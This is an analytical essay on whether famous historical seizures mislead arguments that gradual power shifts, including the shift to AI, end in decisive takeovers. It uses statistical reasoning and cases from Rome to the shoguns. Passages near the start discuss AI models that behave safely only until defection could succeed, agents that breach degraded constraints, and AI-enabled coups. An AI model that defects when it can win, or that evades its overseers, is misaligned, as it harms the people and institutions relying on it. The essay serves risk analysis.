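# Do the famous cases mislead? Selection bias in the claim that gradual power shifts end in seizures

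## What the argument from past seizures claims, and how choosing cases can distort it

A gradual power shift is a change, over years or generations, in who really controls a state, a territory or an institution. Some of these shifts have ended in a decisive seizure, which is a short act, forced or illegal, after which the side that lost control could not soon recover it. The best-known case is the fall of the Roman Republic. Writers who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite such cases, because people may be handing power to AI systems slowly too. Critics reply that people remember these shifts because of how they ended, and that many other slow shifts, such as the rise of Parliament over the British Crown or the negotiated independence of colonies, did not end in a seizure. They attribute the pattern to selection bias, meaning that it comes from how people picked the cases.

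In the usual argument from past seizures, power drifted for years while the offices and ceremonies stayed much the same. Then one act settled who was in control, and the losers found they had no means left to undo it. The standard examples are Julius Caesar and his heir Octavian in Rome, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte's coup in France in 1851, the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in October 1917, and Hitler's takeover of the German state in 1933. Governments, companies and armies may hand work and decisions to AI in similarly small steps, so by this reasoning the AI transition could also pass quietly until a single act, by AI systems or the people who command them, decides who is in control.

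A commenter on the essay *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* made the same point briefly, noting that European colonialism took several hundred years but the events that stripped people of power, such as the campaigns of Cortés and Pizarro, were fairly quick. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a country, includes an invented scenario that follows the same pattern. A head of state centralises AI development, gains sole access to the best systems, wins landslides, invokes emergency powers, and finally dissolves the legislature when nobody can stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) focuses more on the speed of the seizure than on the gradual shift before it. It uses the Chilean coup of 1973 as a precedent for sudden AI takeover because an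 established system lost control quickly and could not easily regain it.

### Why the ending matters for AI

Much of people's trust in an AI system comes from its record. If the transition contains a decisive moment, that record may be a poor guide to what the system will do then.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the point with a co-worker called Bob. To find out whether Bob would be a safe dictator of the country, someone might first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople can still beat Bob up, and he knows it. As a real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, an option he didn't have in the trial. On this account, developers are in the same position because they can safely test only AI systems that could not win.

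Two papers give a logical version of the worry, that good behaviour in one setting can't rule out dangerous behaviour in another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a condition E that holds throughout training but stops holding once the system is in use. Training on safe answers then fits two descriptions equally well, "safe" and "safe while E holds, dangerous otherwise", which the paper calls "saferous". The argument from past seizures supplies a candidate for E, namely that the system has no chance of winning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion more formally. When an observer tries to predict what an AI will do in a new setting from what it did in another, two different internal models can match everything the observer saw and still favour different decisions in the new setting. Neither paper gives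 a reason to think the dangerous reading is the likely one.

An experiment gives this point some support. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) ran AI agents built on five models through six kinds of operational task, for a total of 1,200 runs. It varied how hard the task pushed the agent toward its goal, whether the constraints on the agent had degraded, and whether the agent had an unsafe action it could carry out. No agent went out of control in the 600 runs that offered no such action. Failures clustered where constraints had degraded and an unsafe action was available. Part of this is true by construction, since an agent can't take an action that isn't available, so those 600 runs offer little reassurance. The experiment also tested workplace boundaries, which are very different from control of a state.

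Some people doubt that there will be a decisive moment. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant wrote that there "isn't one 'Game Day'". They argued that developers release a series of models, each slightly more capable and trusted with slightly more, so a tendency to deceive or disobey should show up in small failures, then in larger ones, well before any system could take over. Another participant replied that developers can fix every failure they see and still miss the one that appears only when a takeover would succeed (what AI safety researchers call a decisive defection opportunity). The first participant granted that AI systems built deeply enough into infrastructure could do unlimited damage if they all turned against people at once, so the two disagree mainly about whether warnings would come first.

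Whether gradual power shifts end in seizures affects what people should do now. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, asks whether people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas the danger of a takeover or coup may not be plain until it is too late. A slow transition without a decisive act might leave room for correction, but one that ends in a seizure needs safeguards in place beforehand.

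### How a gradual shift can end

A seizure is one ending among several.

| Ending | What happens | Who has control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive seizure | A short, forced or illegal act settles the matter | The side that acted; the losers cannot soon recover it |
| Completed transfer without seizure | Control passes fully to the rising side with no single decisive act | The rising side |
| Stable sharing | The shift stops partway | Both sides keep real power |
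| Reversal | The declining side regains what it had lost | The side that had been declining |
| Unresolved | The shift is still under way when the data end | Nobody knows yet |

In a completed transfer (the second row), no seizure occurs, but the declining side still loses control and everything else it would have lost in a coup. Both sides of the debate tend to overlook this outcome and talk as though a shift either ends in a coup or ends well.

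Several writers on AI expect gradual shifts in power to end without a seizure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental improvements in AI, with no abrupt takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people become less able to steer these systems through voting and consumer choice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process in armies and markets. Each decision to automate saves time or money and looks sensible, and the next becomes harder to refuse, until nobody can remove the AI without risking collapse. Even *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels for AI catastrophe that relies heavily on conquests and coups, draws this lesson from the British East India Company, a trading firm that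 gradually came to govern much of India. The essay argues that control could move to AI systems in the same way, "even without a single dramatic coup".

A critic who shows that most gradual power shifts ended quietly has answered the prediction of a seizure, but hasn't shown whether a quiet transfer would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI shares human aims.

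Stories of gradual drift often leave out two other outcomes, stable sharing of power and reversal. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual AI scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and push back, so a trend may branch, reverse or break off suddenly. Jedlička uses history as illustration and doesn't count cases, so the paper adds possible endings but doesn't show how common each one is.

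Unresolved cases create a more technical problem, because a researcher who counts a shift still in progress as "no seizure" is guessing how it will end. V-Dem's *ERT Codebook* (2020), the manual for a large dataset on countries moving toward or away from democracy, has one variable for the outcome of an episode of democratic decline and a separate one for whether the episode is "censored", a statistical term meaning that the data stop before the episode ends.

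It can also be hard to tell a seizure from a quiet transfer. *Disempowerment spirals* points out that the point of no return usually comes well before the losing side has lost everything. A dramatic act may then only make public a loss that was already permanent, so two careful historians could classify the same case differently.

### Three claims that people run together

"Slow shifts of power end in seizures" can mean three things.

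The weakest claim is that a seizure *can* follow years of drift. One sound example proves it, however that example was found. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* makes this kind of claim. It takes thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong and matches each with past cases where a similar pattern had already done serious harm. Picking cases by their result is a reasonable way to show that something is possible.

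A stronger claim is that drift *usually* ends in seizure. To establish that, we have to count every gradual shift the claim covers, including the dull ones, and find the share that ended in seizure, which is called the base rate. Examples alone can't show this share, however many there are.

The strongest claim is that drift *causes* seizure, for instance because each loss leaves the declining side less able to resist the next. Testing this means comparing places where power drifted with similar places where it didn't. Cases chosen because of how they ended can't establish either of the two stronger claims. Methodologists call this way of choosing cases selecting on the dependent variable. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains that it provides only half the information needed, because it shows what the chosen cases have in common but not whether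 the cases left out had it too.

Much of the confusion comes from two percentages that sound alike. One is the share of seizures that came after drift. The other is the share of drifts that ended in seizure. Suppose that some period of history contained 200 gradual power shifts, of which 20 ended in a decisive seizure, and that another 5 seizures came out of nowhere. Then 20 of the 25 seizures, or 80%, followed a long drift. But only 20 of the 200 drifts, or 10%, led to one. A historian who starts from seizures and looks backward will find drift nearly everywhere and may well come away thinking that drift is ominous. Someone living through a drift wants the 10%. (That is no small number if the loss is permanent, but it is a long way from "usually".)

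Neither percentage shows whether drift causes seizures. If the 5 sudden seizures happened among 1,000 comparable periods without drift, the rate without drift was 0.5%, and places with drift had 20 times the risk. If they happened among only 50 such periods, the rate was 10%, the same as with drift, and the drift made no difference. Even the twentyfold gap could have another cause, such as a lost war that both weakened the government and led to the coup.

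Real counts of seizures have the same limit. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A researcher could study each one and learn how many followed a gradual power shift, but not how many such shifts ended without a coup, because those cases aren't on the list. Forethought says only that leaders who dismantle the checks on their power end up staging an executive coup "in extreme cases".

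### How fame distorts the count

Now suppose that nobody has the full list of 200 shifts, and that people argue from the ones they have heard of. A seizure makes a good story because it has a date and a villain, so assume that historians have made half of the 20 seizures famous, but only 2% of the other 180 shifts.

| | Ended in seizure | Did not | Share ending in seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gradual shifts | 20 | 180 | 10% |
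| Chance of becoming famous | 50% | 2% | |
| Famous shifts | 10 | 3.6 (about 4) | about 74% |

The famous list has 10 seizures and about 4 other cases. Anyone who reasons from it will conclude that roughly three in four slow shifts end in a seizure, when the true figure is one in ten. Every case on the list is real, and the historians may have described each one perfectly.

The calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in odds. The true odds of a seizure are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Seizures are 25 times as likely to become famous (50% against 2%), so the odds on the famous list are 25 to 9:

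P(seizure | famous) = 25 / (25 + 9) ≈ 0.74

Only the ratio between the two chances of fame matters. If seizures were 5 times as likely to become famous, they would make up 36% of the list. At 9 times they would make up half, and at 100 times 92%. The list would also be 74% seizures if about 74% of slow shifts really did end in seizure and both kinds of case were equally likely to become famous. We can't tell from the list alone which explanation is right. Weighting the cases could correct for the difference in fame, but we would need evidence from outside the list about how likely each kind of case was to become famous.

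The 50% and 2% figures are invented, but the process they illustrate is real. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, observes that social scientists take their cases from historians' accounts, and that historians differ in the implicit theories they use to decide what was important. A political scientist who collects well-documented power shifts from these accounts inherits those decisions, and reading more accounts of the same kind won't undo them.

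Even a researcher who tries to count every case can get a distorted result, because people often recognise a drift only once they know where it led. The last years of Germany's Weimar Republic look like a slide toward dictatorship because we know that Hitler took power in 1933. If half of the 180 uneventful shifts never struck anyone as power shifts, the researcher would find 20 seizures among 110 cases and report 18% instead of 10%. Separately, if 40 of the 180 were still in progress when the count ended, the final share of seizures among all 200 shifts could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

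## The case for citing shifts that ended in seizure

Relying on famous cases distorts claims about how often gradual power shifts end in seizure, or why they do. But the fall of the Roman Republic can still show that such an outcome is possible, even if it isn't typical, as long as the account is accurate. Writers who warn about AI mostly use such cases only to show what can happen, though some of their sentences make stronger claims.

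### What the writers claim for their precedents

The largest collection is James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*. Miller compiled it because nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, so warnings about one are easy to dismiss as fearmongering. Such warnings are harder to dismiss if something similar to what they describe has already happened. The examples include Caesar and the Bolsheviks, but also cancer cells, cuckoos, Volkswagen's emissions software and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI within five days of the board removing him in November 2023.

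The part most relevant to power shifts is about rulers who hired soldiers and then lost control of them. The Ayyubid sultans of Egypt built an army from enslaved boys, the mamluks, whom they cut off from family and homeland so that they would depend only on the court. When Sultan al-Salih Ayyub died in the middle of a war, mamluk officers held the main army, the forts and the treasury, and within a few years they had replaced the dynasty. Other employers survived, including Carthage, which outlasted its mutinous mercenaries in a war of several years. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, the Ottoman infantry corps that had killed one reforming sultan and blocked the army reforms of another. The Wagner Group, a Russian private army, sent columns toward Moscow in 2023 but didn't bring down the government. So even among forces that Miller picked because they turned on their employers,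 several failed to take over.

The essay's conclusion goes beyond the claim that gradual shifts can end in seizure. It says that people are stepping into roles that history has shown to be "fatally exposed", and that "again and again" the losers were those who let a more capable force inside their defences. That is true of the cases it lists, but it would be true of any list compiled by looking for such losers. The essay omits hired armies that served out their contracts and went home. In the discussion under *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller agreed that the essay would have been stronger "if it included successful defenses".

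*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* says more cautiously that the coup in Chile "illustrates the possibility" of a sudden loss of control. It notes that humans carried out the whole coup, and it gives no probability for an AI version. On 11 September 1973 the Chilean military overthrew President Salvador Allende, ending 46 years of democratic rule and beginning a dictatorship that lasted 17 years. Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, up from 36% in 1970, but this support gave him no means of keeping the army loyal.

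For gradual loss of control, the same paper uses a different precedent, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Over several years, trading firms had handed more and more of their work to fast algorithms. Then, in less than half an hour, the leading US share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded. This slow shift did end in a sudden event, but the loss was temporary. The seizure of power in Chile lasted, but the paper describes no slow loss of power before it (Allende's side was gaining votes). Neither precedent is a gradual shift that ended in a decisive seizure.

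Forethought uses past coups to work out what a coup needs. It says mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Successful coups sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as the plotters could keep the rest of the army from stepping in. Forethought then argues that AI could remove the need to win anyone over, because a leader could replace soldiers with machines that obey one person.

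According to this argument, coups have been rare in mature democracies because soldiers were reluctant to carry them out, and that check may disappear if armies deploy machines that lack this reluctance. The past rarity of coups therefore doesn't refute the argument. A critic would have to show that soldiers' reluctance wasn't what prevented coups, or that armies won't deploy such machines.

### One case shows that it can happen

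The best defence of citing seizures is that one good example is enough to prove the weakest claim, that a seizure can happen. Critics of the practice accept this. Chile shows that a country with decades of elections behind it can lose its government in a day.

This defence also supports very little, because an event is possible whether its chance is one in two or one in a million. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a blog post on forecasting, argues that stories in general are good at conveying a concrete risk but bad at predicting the future, because most of them are too specific to be probable and their causal chains are too short and simple.

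Further examples show that the possibility of a gradual shift ending in seizure doesn't depend on one odd setting, such as the late Roman army. A collection as varied as Miller's shows this well, but it still gives no base rate.

### What close study of a seizure can show

In Petrograd in October 1917, the Bolsheviks' Military Revolutionary Committee quietly took over telephone exchanges, bridges, railway stations and government buildings. Their rivals had broader support but couldn't coordinate a response in time to stop them. A table of coups and dates would leave this out. Anyone who wants to know what to guard has to study how particular seizures worked.

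King, Keohane and Verba wrote in a 1994 textbook that a study in which every case has the same outcome can teach "nothing whatsoever" about the causes of that outcome. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, thought this too sweeping. When researchers know little about an outcome, studying one or two cases closely may teach them more than a broad comparison of cases they never come to understand. It can suggest new explanations, which later studies can test against more cases. It can also help researchers reason about what would have happened if, for example, loyal troops had held the Petrograd telephone exchanges.

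Close study of a case doesn't fully escape selection bias. Evidence about who gave an order, or which regiment stayed in barracks, comes from inside the case and doesn't rest on comparing it with others. Collier and Mahoney considered the argument that such evidence therefore avoids the bias, and they rejected it. The evidence helps with a different problem, having too few observations, because one case can yield many, but it doesn't make an unusual case typical.

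They explain why with an invented data set, in which the cause is how active citizens are in public life and the outcome is how well their government performs. Across all the cases, each extra point of civic activity goes with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among only the governments that score 120 or more for performance, on a scale that runs to 200, the figure falls to 0.18. This happens because a place with little civic activity can reach 120 only if something else has raised its score. The high scorers therefore include unusually many places where other causes were at work, which makes civic activity look less important than it is.

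The same thing could happen with power shifts. Suppose that a historian ranks shifts by how completely the losing side lost, and studies only the worst. A state where power had drifted only a little would reach that list only if something else had gone badly wrong, such as a lost war. Among the listed cases, the amount of drift would then seem to matter less than it really does. So choosing cases by their endings can exaggerate how *often* drift ends in seizure and, in the same list, hide how much drift contributes to it. Critics who mention only the exaggeration leave out the part that favours the people they are criticising. (It is a tendency, though, and doesn't show that drift contributes anything.)

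Historians face a further risk, which Collier and Mahoney call "complexification based on extreme cases". A historian of 1917 will find the war, the divided rivals and the disciplined committee, and may be right about all of them, but would be wrong to assume that the same combination governs power shifts in general. Close study can establish how power changed hands in Petrograd and suggest causes to test elsewhere, but it can't show what share of slow shifts end the same way.

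### When the loss is rare but lasting

Someone might accept that few gradual shifts end in seizure and still argue that those few deserve most of the attention because nobody can undo a seizure, just as people insure their houses although most houses never burn down.

Suppose that adopting a safeguard does 1 unit of harm, that a seizure would do 100, and that the safeguard halves the chance of a seizure. The safeguard is then worth having whenever that chance is above 2%. In the example from the previous section, the true rate was 10% and the famous cases suggested 74%. Both are well above 2%, so someone misled by the famous cases would still have made the right decision.

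The frequency still matters, however. If the true chance were 1%, the safeguard would cost twice what it saved, and a list of famous seizures can't show whether the chance is above or below 2%. High stakes lower the frequency that the argument needs, but showing that a seizure can happen still doesn't show that it happens often enough to act on. The exception is a loss so large that almost any chance of it would justify the cost, and then the argument depends on the size of the loss and hardly at all on the example of Rome.

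The old cases are also weaker evidence for permanence than they first seem. Chile's dictatorship ended after 17 years. Napoleon, another of Miller's examples, reorganised much of Europe before a coalition removed him. Forethought bases its case for lasting rule on AI itself: a ruler who no longer needed people could replace even close allies with loyal systems, and could set AI systems to pursue the same goals far into the future. That could be right even if every human seizure so far had been temporary. But if a quiet transfer of control to AI were just as hard to reverse, the argument from stakes would apply equally to it.

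### What every seizure needed

Looking only at seizures is the correct way to test whether a condition is necessary for a seizure. A condition is necessary if no seizure happens without it, so only a seizure that lacked the condition can refute the claim. A researcher should therefore collect seizures and check each one for the condition. Shifts that ended without a seizure don't help, because they are consistent with the claim whether or not the condition was present.

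Collier and Mahoney come close to making this defence. They point out that comparing cases with the same outcome, which John Stuart Mill called the method of agreement, works by elimination. If one of the cases lacked a factor, the outcome can't have required it. They also suggest that scholars who think only about how much a factor raises the chance of an outcome read Charles Ragin's *The Comparative Method*, which presents a method for finding necessary and sufficient conditions.

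Power can be seized without gradually shifting first. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with a few hundred men, and Inca power had not been passing into Spanish hands for generations beforehand. This one case is enough to show that preventing gradual shifts would not prevent every seizure.

A better candidate for a necessary condition comes from Forethought's account of coups, which holds that plotters have always needed many other people to cooperate. This claim can be checked coup by coup, unlike the claim that successful plotters were the ones nobody stopped, which is true by definition. It would also be useful, because removing a necessary condition prevents every seizure that depends on it, whatever the base rate. Forethought worries that AI would let plotters do without other people, and one of its remedies is to restore a similar obstacle by arranging military command so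 that no single person controls enough AI systems to stage a coup.

The strength of such a test depends on how many seizures it includes. If a fraction *q* of all seizures lacked the condition, the chance that ten seizures drawn at random would all have it is (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.26. So even if all ten cases have the condition, about a quarter of all seizures could still be exceptions. If thirty out of thirty have it, nearly a tenth could be. The calculation also assumes a random draw from all seizures, which a list of famous ones is not. If historians best remember the seizures that had a long build-up, a condition typical of long build-ups will look necessary even if it isn't.

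Even if a condition passes the test, that doesn't show that it usually leads to seizure. Every successful army coup needed soldiers, but nearly every state has soldiers, and in most years nearly all of those states have no coup.

### Which shifts the claim is about

Whether a set of cases is biased depends on the population it is supposed to represent, and Collier and Mahoney found that many disputes over selection bias were really about which population that was. Theda Skocpol, for example, limited her explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies. Geddes tested the explanation on Latin American countries, and it did badly. Collier and Mahoney replied that those countries lay outside Skocpol's limits, so the result might reflect different causes there rather than a biased choice of cases.

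They made a similar allowance for Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who studied American attempts to deter attacks and looked almost entirely at attempts that failed. That selection was reasonable for explaining why failures took different forms, but it became a problem when George and Smoke used the failures to judge deterrence theory as a whole. By the same reasoning, a historian may compare Caesar's seizure with Lenin's to learn why one took a civil war and the other began with the capture of a few buildings in the capital, without also studying shifts that did not end in seizure.

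A writer on AI could use this defence by limiting the claim to, say, states in which the rising side commands its own troops. Quiet changes of control in universities or trading firms would then be irrelevant. But the writer would need a causal reason for the limit, and would have to set that limit before looking at how the cases ended. Limiting the claim to "shifts that reached a crisis" would still select cases by their outcome. The defence hardly applies to Miller's catalogue, whose strength is its range, from the Praetorian Guard to parasitic fungi.

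Other republics are relevant even if a writer is interested only in Rome. The claim that drift caused the Republic to fall implies something about what would have happened without the drift, and other republics are evidence about that. Collier and Mahoney admit that many scholars find this counterintuitive.

More than two decades after the first warnings, Seawright reported in *Beyond Mill* that the criticisms by Geddes and by King, Keohane and Verba "have been disputed" and no longer receive sustained attention from specialists in qualitative methods. This gives limited support to people who cite famous seizures, because the dispute was about inferring causes from a few cases, and nobody in it defended estimating a frequency from a list of memorable ones.

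Seawright also thinks that comparing a few cases is a weak way to find causes, however the cases were chosen. If power drifted in one country and not in another, we can conclude that drift made the difference only by assuming that the first country, without the drift, would have ended up exactly as the second did. Seawright tests this kind of assumption on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard, and finds that even they differ in too many ways that might matter. Two states will differ in far more. The objection applies equally to comparing Rome with a calmer republic to prove that drift is dangerous and to comparing Rome with Britain to prove that it is harmless.

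## The case that the famous list misleads

The best evidence for the critics' objection comes from Geddes, though her paper isn't about Rome or coups. She took three respected social science arguments that relied on cases or dates chosen because of how things turned out, and checked them against the countries and years left out. All three looked much weaker afterwards.

### Labour repression and economic growth

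Scholars who wanted to know why a few poor countries had industrialised so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government kept tight control over workers during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they had sensible reasons, such as that quiet unions keep skilled labour cheap for exporters and reassure foreign investors. But they hadn't checked whether other governments had repressed workers just as hard without achieving fast growth.

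Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports. A score of 1 meant free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes, as in India or Jamaica. A 4 meant that unions were illegal or fully controlled by the state, strikes were very rare, or violence against workers was very severe, as in Syria or in Chile after the 1973 coup. She compared these scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982, leaving out Communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those that spent more than a third of the period in civil war.

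The theory fits the East Asian countries well. Their r² is 0.56, meaning that 56% of the variation in growth is associated with differences in repression. Across the developing world, r² falls to 0.07, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The East Asian result is more worrying for historians, because a scholar could get it without deliberately choosing successful countries. Specialists study the region they know, but East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant choosing fast growers. Someone who draws every example of a power shift from the few countries whose history they learned at school could make the same mistake if those countries happened to have unusually many seizures.

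Geddes also tested the theory on more industrialised countries alone, since a defender could reply that it was only ever about countries past the first stage of industrialisation. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, r² was 0.01. The points formed a rough hump, with moderate repression going with the fastest growth, but Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea may have produced it by themselves, and it flattened markedly when she included a few more countries.

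She didn't claim to have refuted the theory. Her test compares only repression and growth, so an analysis that included other influences on growth might bring the link back. Her scores are also rough. If a country's level of repression had changed sharply, she generally scored the later regime, so some of the growth of the 1960s is matched with a government that came to power afterwards. Still, she found repression just as often in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones, and nobody could have learned that from the five success stories. Similarly, the famous seizures may all have followed a long drift even if such drifts are just as common where no seizure occurs.

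### Foreign threats and revolution

Theda Skocpol's explanation of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions is harder to criticize for selection bias, because she also looked at some countries that had no revolution. In her account, a military threat from abroad pushes officials into reforms. The upper class resists the reforms, and if it has its own wealth and a share of political power, its resistance splits the elite. Peasants whose villages run their own affairs can then rise up.

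Skocpol tested the later steps of this chain. Prussia and Japan faced threats at least as severe as France's, but their upper classes lacked the independence to block reform, and the elite held together. In the English Civil War and in Germany in 1848, the elite did split, but the peasants were too closely supervised to take advantage. She had no such comparison for the first step, from foreign threat. Geddes doubted that step because eighteenth-century France was arguably the most powerful country in the world and surely less threatened than its neighbours.

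To test it, she needed countries that already had the right kinds of upper class and village. She judged that nine Spanish-American countries qualified: Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay. She defined "threat" strictly, as a lost war that came with invasion or loss of territory, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
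|---|---|---|
| Defeated within the previous 20 years | Bolivia (revolution in 1952, after losing a war in 1935) | Bolivia (three defeats: 1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (two: 1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
| Not defeated | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | "All others" (no count given) |

She also listed Cuba in 1959 as a doubtful case of revolution without defeat, because it had no mass peasant uprising. She put El Salvador, Peru and Guatemala in brackets because their long-running insurgencies might still have succeeded when she wrote.

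Seven of the eight defeats led to no revolution, which counts against the view that a foreign threat sets off a revolution wherever the social conditions are right. Geddes said the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua are weaker evidence against it, because both countries may have been under foreign pressure that stopped short of a lost war. She added that a definition of threat loose enough to cover those two would also bring in dozens of years in which a threatened country had no revolution.

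Here too she listed reasons for caution. She hadn't drawn the countries at random, they might share some peculiarity that spoils the test, and a lost war is a crude stand-in for what Skocpol meant by threat. (Collier and Mahoney's reply, that these countries lay outside the limits Skocpol had set, is another reason.)

The box without a count also matters. Nine countries with about 165 years of independence each give roughly 74 twenty-year periods. Eight of those periods followed a defeat, and one of the eight, or 12.5%, had a revolution. Of the other 66, two did, or 3%. By this rough estimate, a revolution was about four times as likely after a defeat, as Skocpol would have predicted. But the table has only three revolutions. If they had fallen at random among the 74 periods, at least one would have followed a defeat about 29% of the time, so the fourfold difference is weak evidence.

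The seven quiet defeats therefore show that defeat didn't *usually* lead to revolution in these countries, but it could still have made revolution more likely. Similarly, slow power shifts might make a seizure more likely even if a critic can list some that ended calmly.

### Where the story stops

Geddes's last example is about dates. The economist Albert Hirschman had argued that inflation in Chile was less harmful than it looked, because it let rival groups fight over shares of the national income without violence. He thought the groups would see after a few rounds that the fight was futile, and inflation would come under control.

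The figures seemed to support Hirschman's argument. Prices rose by 84% in 1955 and 33% in 1959, but by only 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, where his study ends. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of learning, even leaving out the hyperinflation that followed. The simpler explanation for the low inflation of 1960 and 1961 is that a conservative president, elected with 31% of the vote, had imposed an orthodox stabilisation programme. Chile had no other conservative government before the army seized power in 1973.

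Geddes allows that a writer may have no choice about the last year of a study, and Hirschman had no later figures to use. But she thinks a more cautious writer would have hesitated to base so much on two low points. Earlier figures in his own table also gave reason for caution, since inflation fell to 8% in 1945 and jumped to 30% the next year, then fell to 12% in 1952 and jumped to 56%.

Adding more countries wouldn't have fixed this problem, because Hirschman chose the right country but stopped too soon. A historian of power shifts can make the same mistake, for example with the Frankish kingdom.

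### The mayors and the shoguns

The Franks ruled much of what is now France and western Germany. During the seventh century their kings, the Merovingians, began losing power to their chief court officials, the mayors of the palace. One family dominated that office from 687. Its best-known member, Charles Martel, grew strong enough to rule for a time without a king, but he never took the crown.

Historians can only guess why Charles Martel left the throne empty. KPU Pressbooks' *Charles Martel, Princeps and Subregulus (Prince and Viceroy)* suggests that he was confident after his military successes, or perhaps wanted to keep his sons and other possible candidates in suspense. The World History Encyclopedia notes that the Merovingians kept the throne for more than a century after their power began to fade, partly because the Franks would accept no other family.

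Anyone who ended the story with Charles Martel's death in 741 would describe a long transfer of control in which the old dynasty kept its title. Ten years later, Charles's son Pepin deposed the last Merovingian, Childeric III, sent him to a monastery and became king.

The most vivid account of the dynasty's decline comes from Einhard, the biographer of Pepin's son Charlemagne. In Fordham University's *The Life of the Emperor Charles*, Einhard describes a king with nothing left but his title, his long hair and his beard, who sat on the throne and played the ruler while the mayor ran the kingdom. Einhard was writing for the family that had taken the throne, and its claim looked stronger if the old kings seemed useless. He also says Pope Stephen ordered the deposition, but Stephen became pope only in 752, and his predecessor, Zachary, had approved it. The kings may therefore have had more power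 than Einhard admits, and if so, Pepin took some power as well as the title in 751.

In Japan, regents from the Fujiwara family governed on behalf of the emperors from the ninth century. At the end of the twelfth century, the military leader Minamoto no Yoritomo received the title of shogun and set up his own government far from the court. Engelsberg Ideas' *A global history of power* describes how the emperor stayed sovereign in name while governing passed to others. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, restricted the emperor's movements and put the imperial household under surveillance. But the emperor still appointed them, and no regent or shogun ever took the throne.

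Officials who hold all the real power don't always take the crown as well. Someone who knew only the Frankish case might expect them to eventually, but Japan's emperors kept the throne under shoguns for most of seven centuries. We can't use these two cases to estimate how often such officials take the crown, because they were chosen for their different endings rather than at random.

The pair also can't explain the difference, although historians have tried to explain the Japanese half of it. Shillony (1999) argues in *Divinity and Gender* that the throne was worth taking, contrary to the common view that it was too weak. Any strongman would have loved its prestige, and only the emperor could make someone a shogun. The court could also delay the appointment, and Yoritomo waited seven years for the title and Tokugawa Ieyasu three. Shillony is just as doubtful that the Japanese spared their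 emperors because they thought they were gods. The Japanese didn't worship living emperors, and usurpers overthrew Egyptian and Roman rulers even though their people did worship them.

Shillony's answer is that people believed the imperial family descended from the sun goddess Amaterasu, so breaking the line would have meant destroying the nation. The emperors also had a passive, motherly role that left government to others. This may be right, but the Franks too would accept only one royal family, and that protected the Merovingians for only about a century.

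Another possible explanation is that Pepin could get approval for a new dynasty from the pope, an authority outside the kingdom, while in Japan the highest source of legitimacy was the throne itself. This explanation was drawn from the two cases, so it was bound to fit them. The two countries also differed in religion, inheritance customs, geography and much else, and any of these differences would fit equally well. Only evidence from other kingdoms with powerful deputies could help show which difference mattered.

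Japan is also a less quiet case than it first appears. In the 1330s Emperor Go-Daigo reversed the shift for a few years by winning back real power. According to Nakasendo Way, a website about one of Japan's old highways, the general Ashikaga Takauji then turned on Go-Daigo, drove him out of Kyoto and enthroned someone from a rival branch of the imperial family. The dynasty survived, but a governing emperor had lost control by force. Ieyasu also won command of the country by force, at the battle of Sekigahara in 1600.

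Whether Japan is a negative case, one where a seizure could have happened and didn't, therefore depends on what "seizure" means. Japan has had none in some fourteen centuries if the word means taking the throne from the imperial family, but several if it means taking control of the government by force. The Frankish case is the reverse, because the crown was taken in 751, when control of the government had already largely passed to the mayors. A researcher has to choose one meaning and use it for both countries. Counting the Frankish crown as a seizure while ignoring Takauji's capture of Kyoto would produce a contrast that comes mostly from switching definitions.

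Japan's case is also famous because of how it ended, since a dynasty's survival can be as memorable as a seizure of power. Shillony calls Japan's the world's oldest reigning dynasty, and asks why Japanese strongmen didn't take the throne when their counterparts elsewhere did. Perhaps strongmen elsewhere usually did take it, but Shillony doesn't count the cases.

### The landed aristocracy, as warning and as comfort

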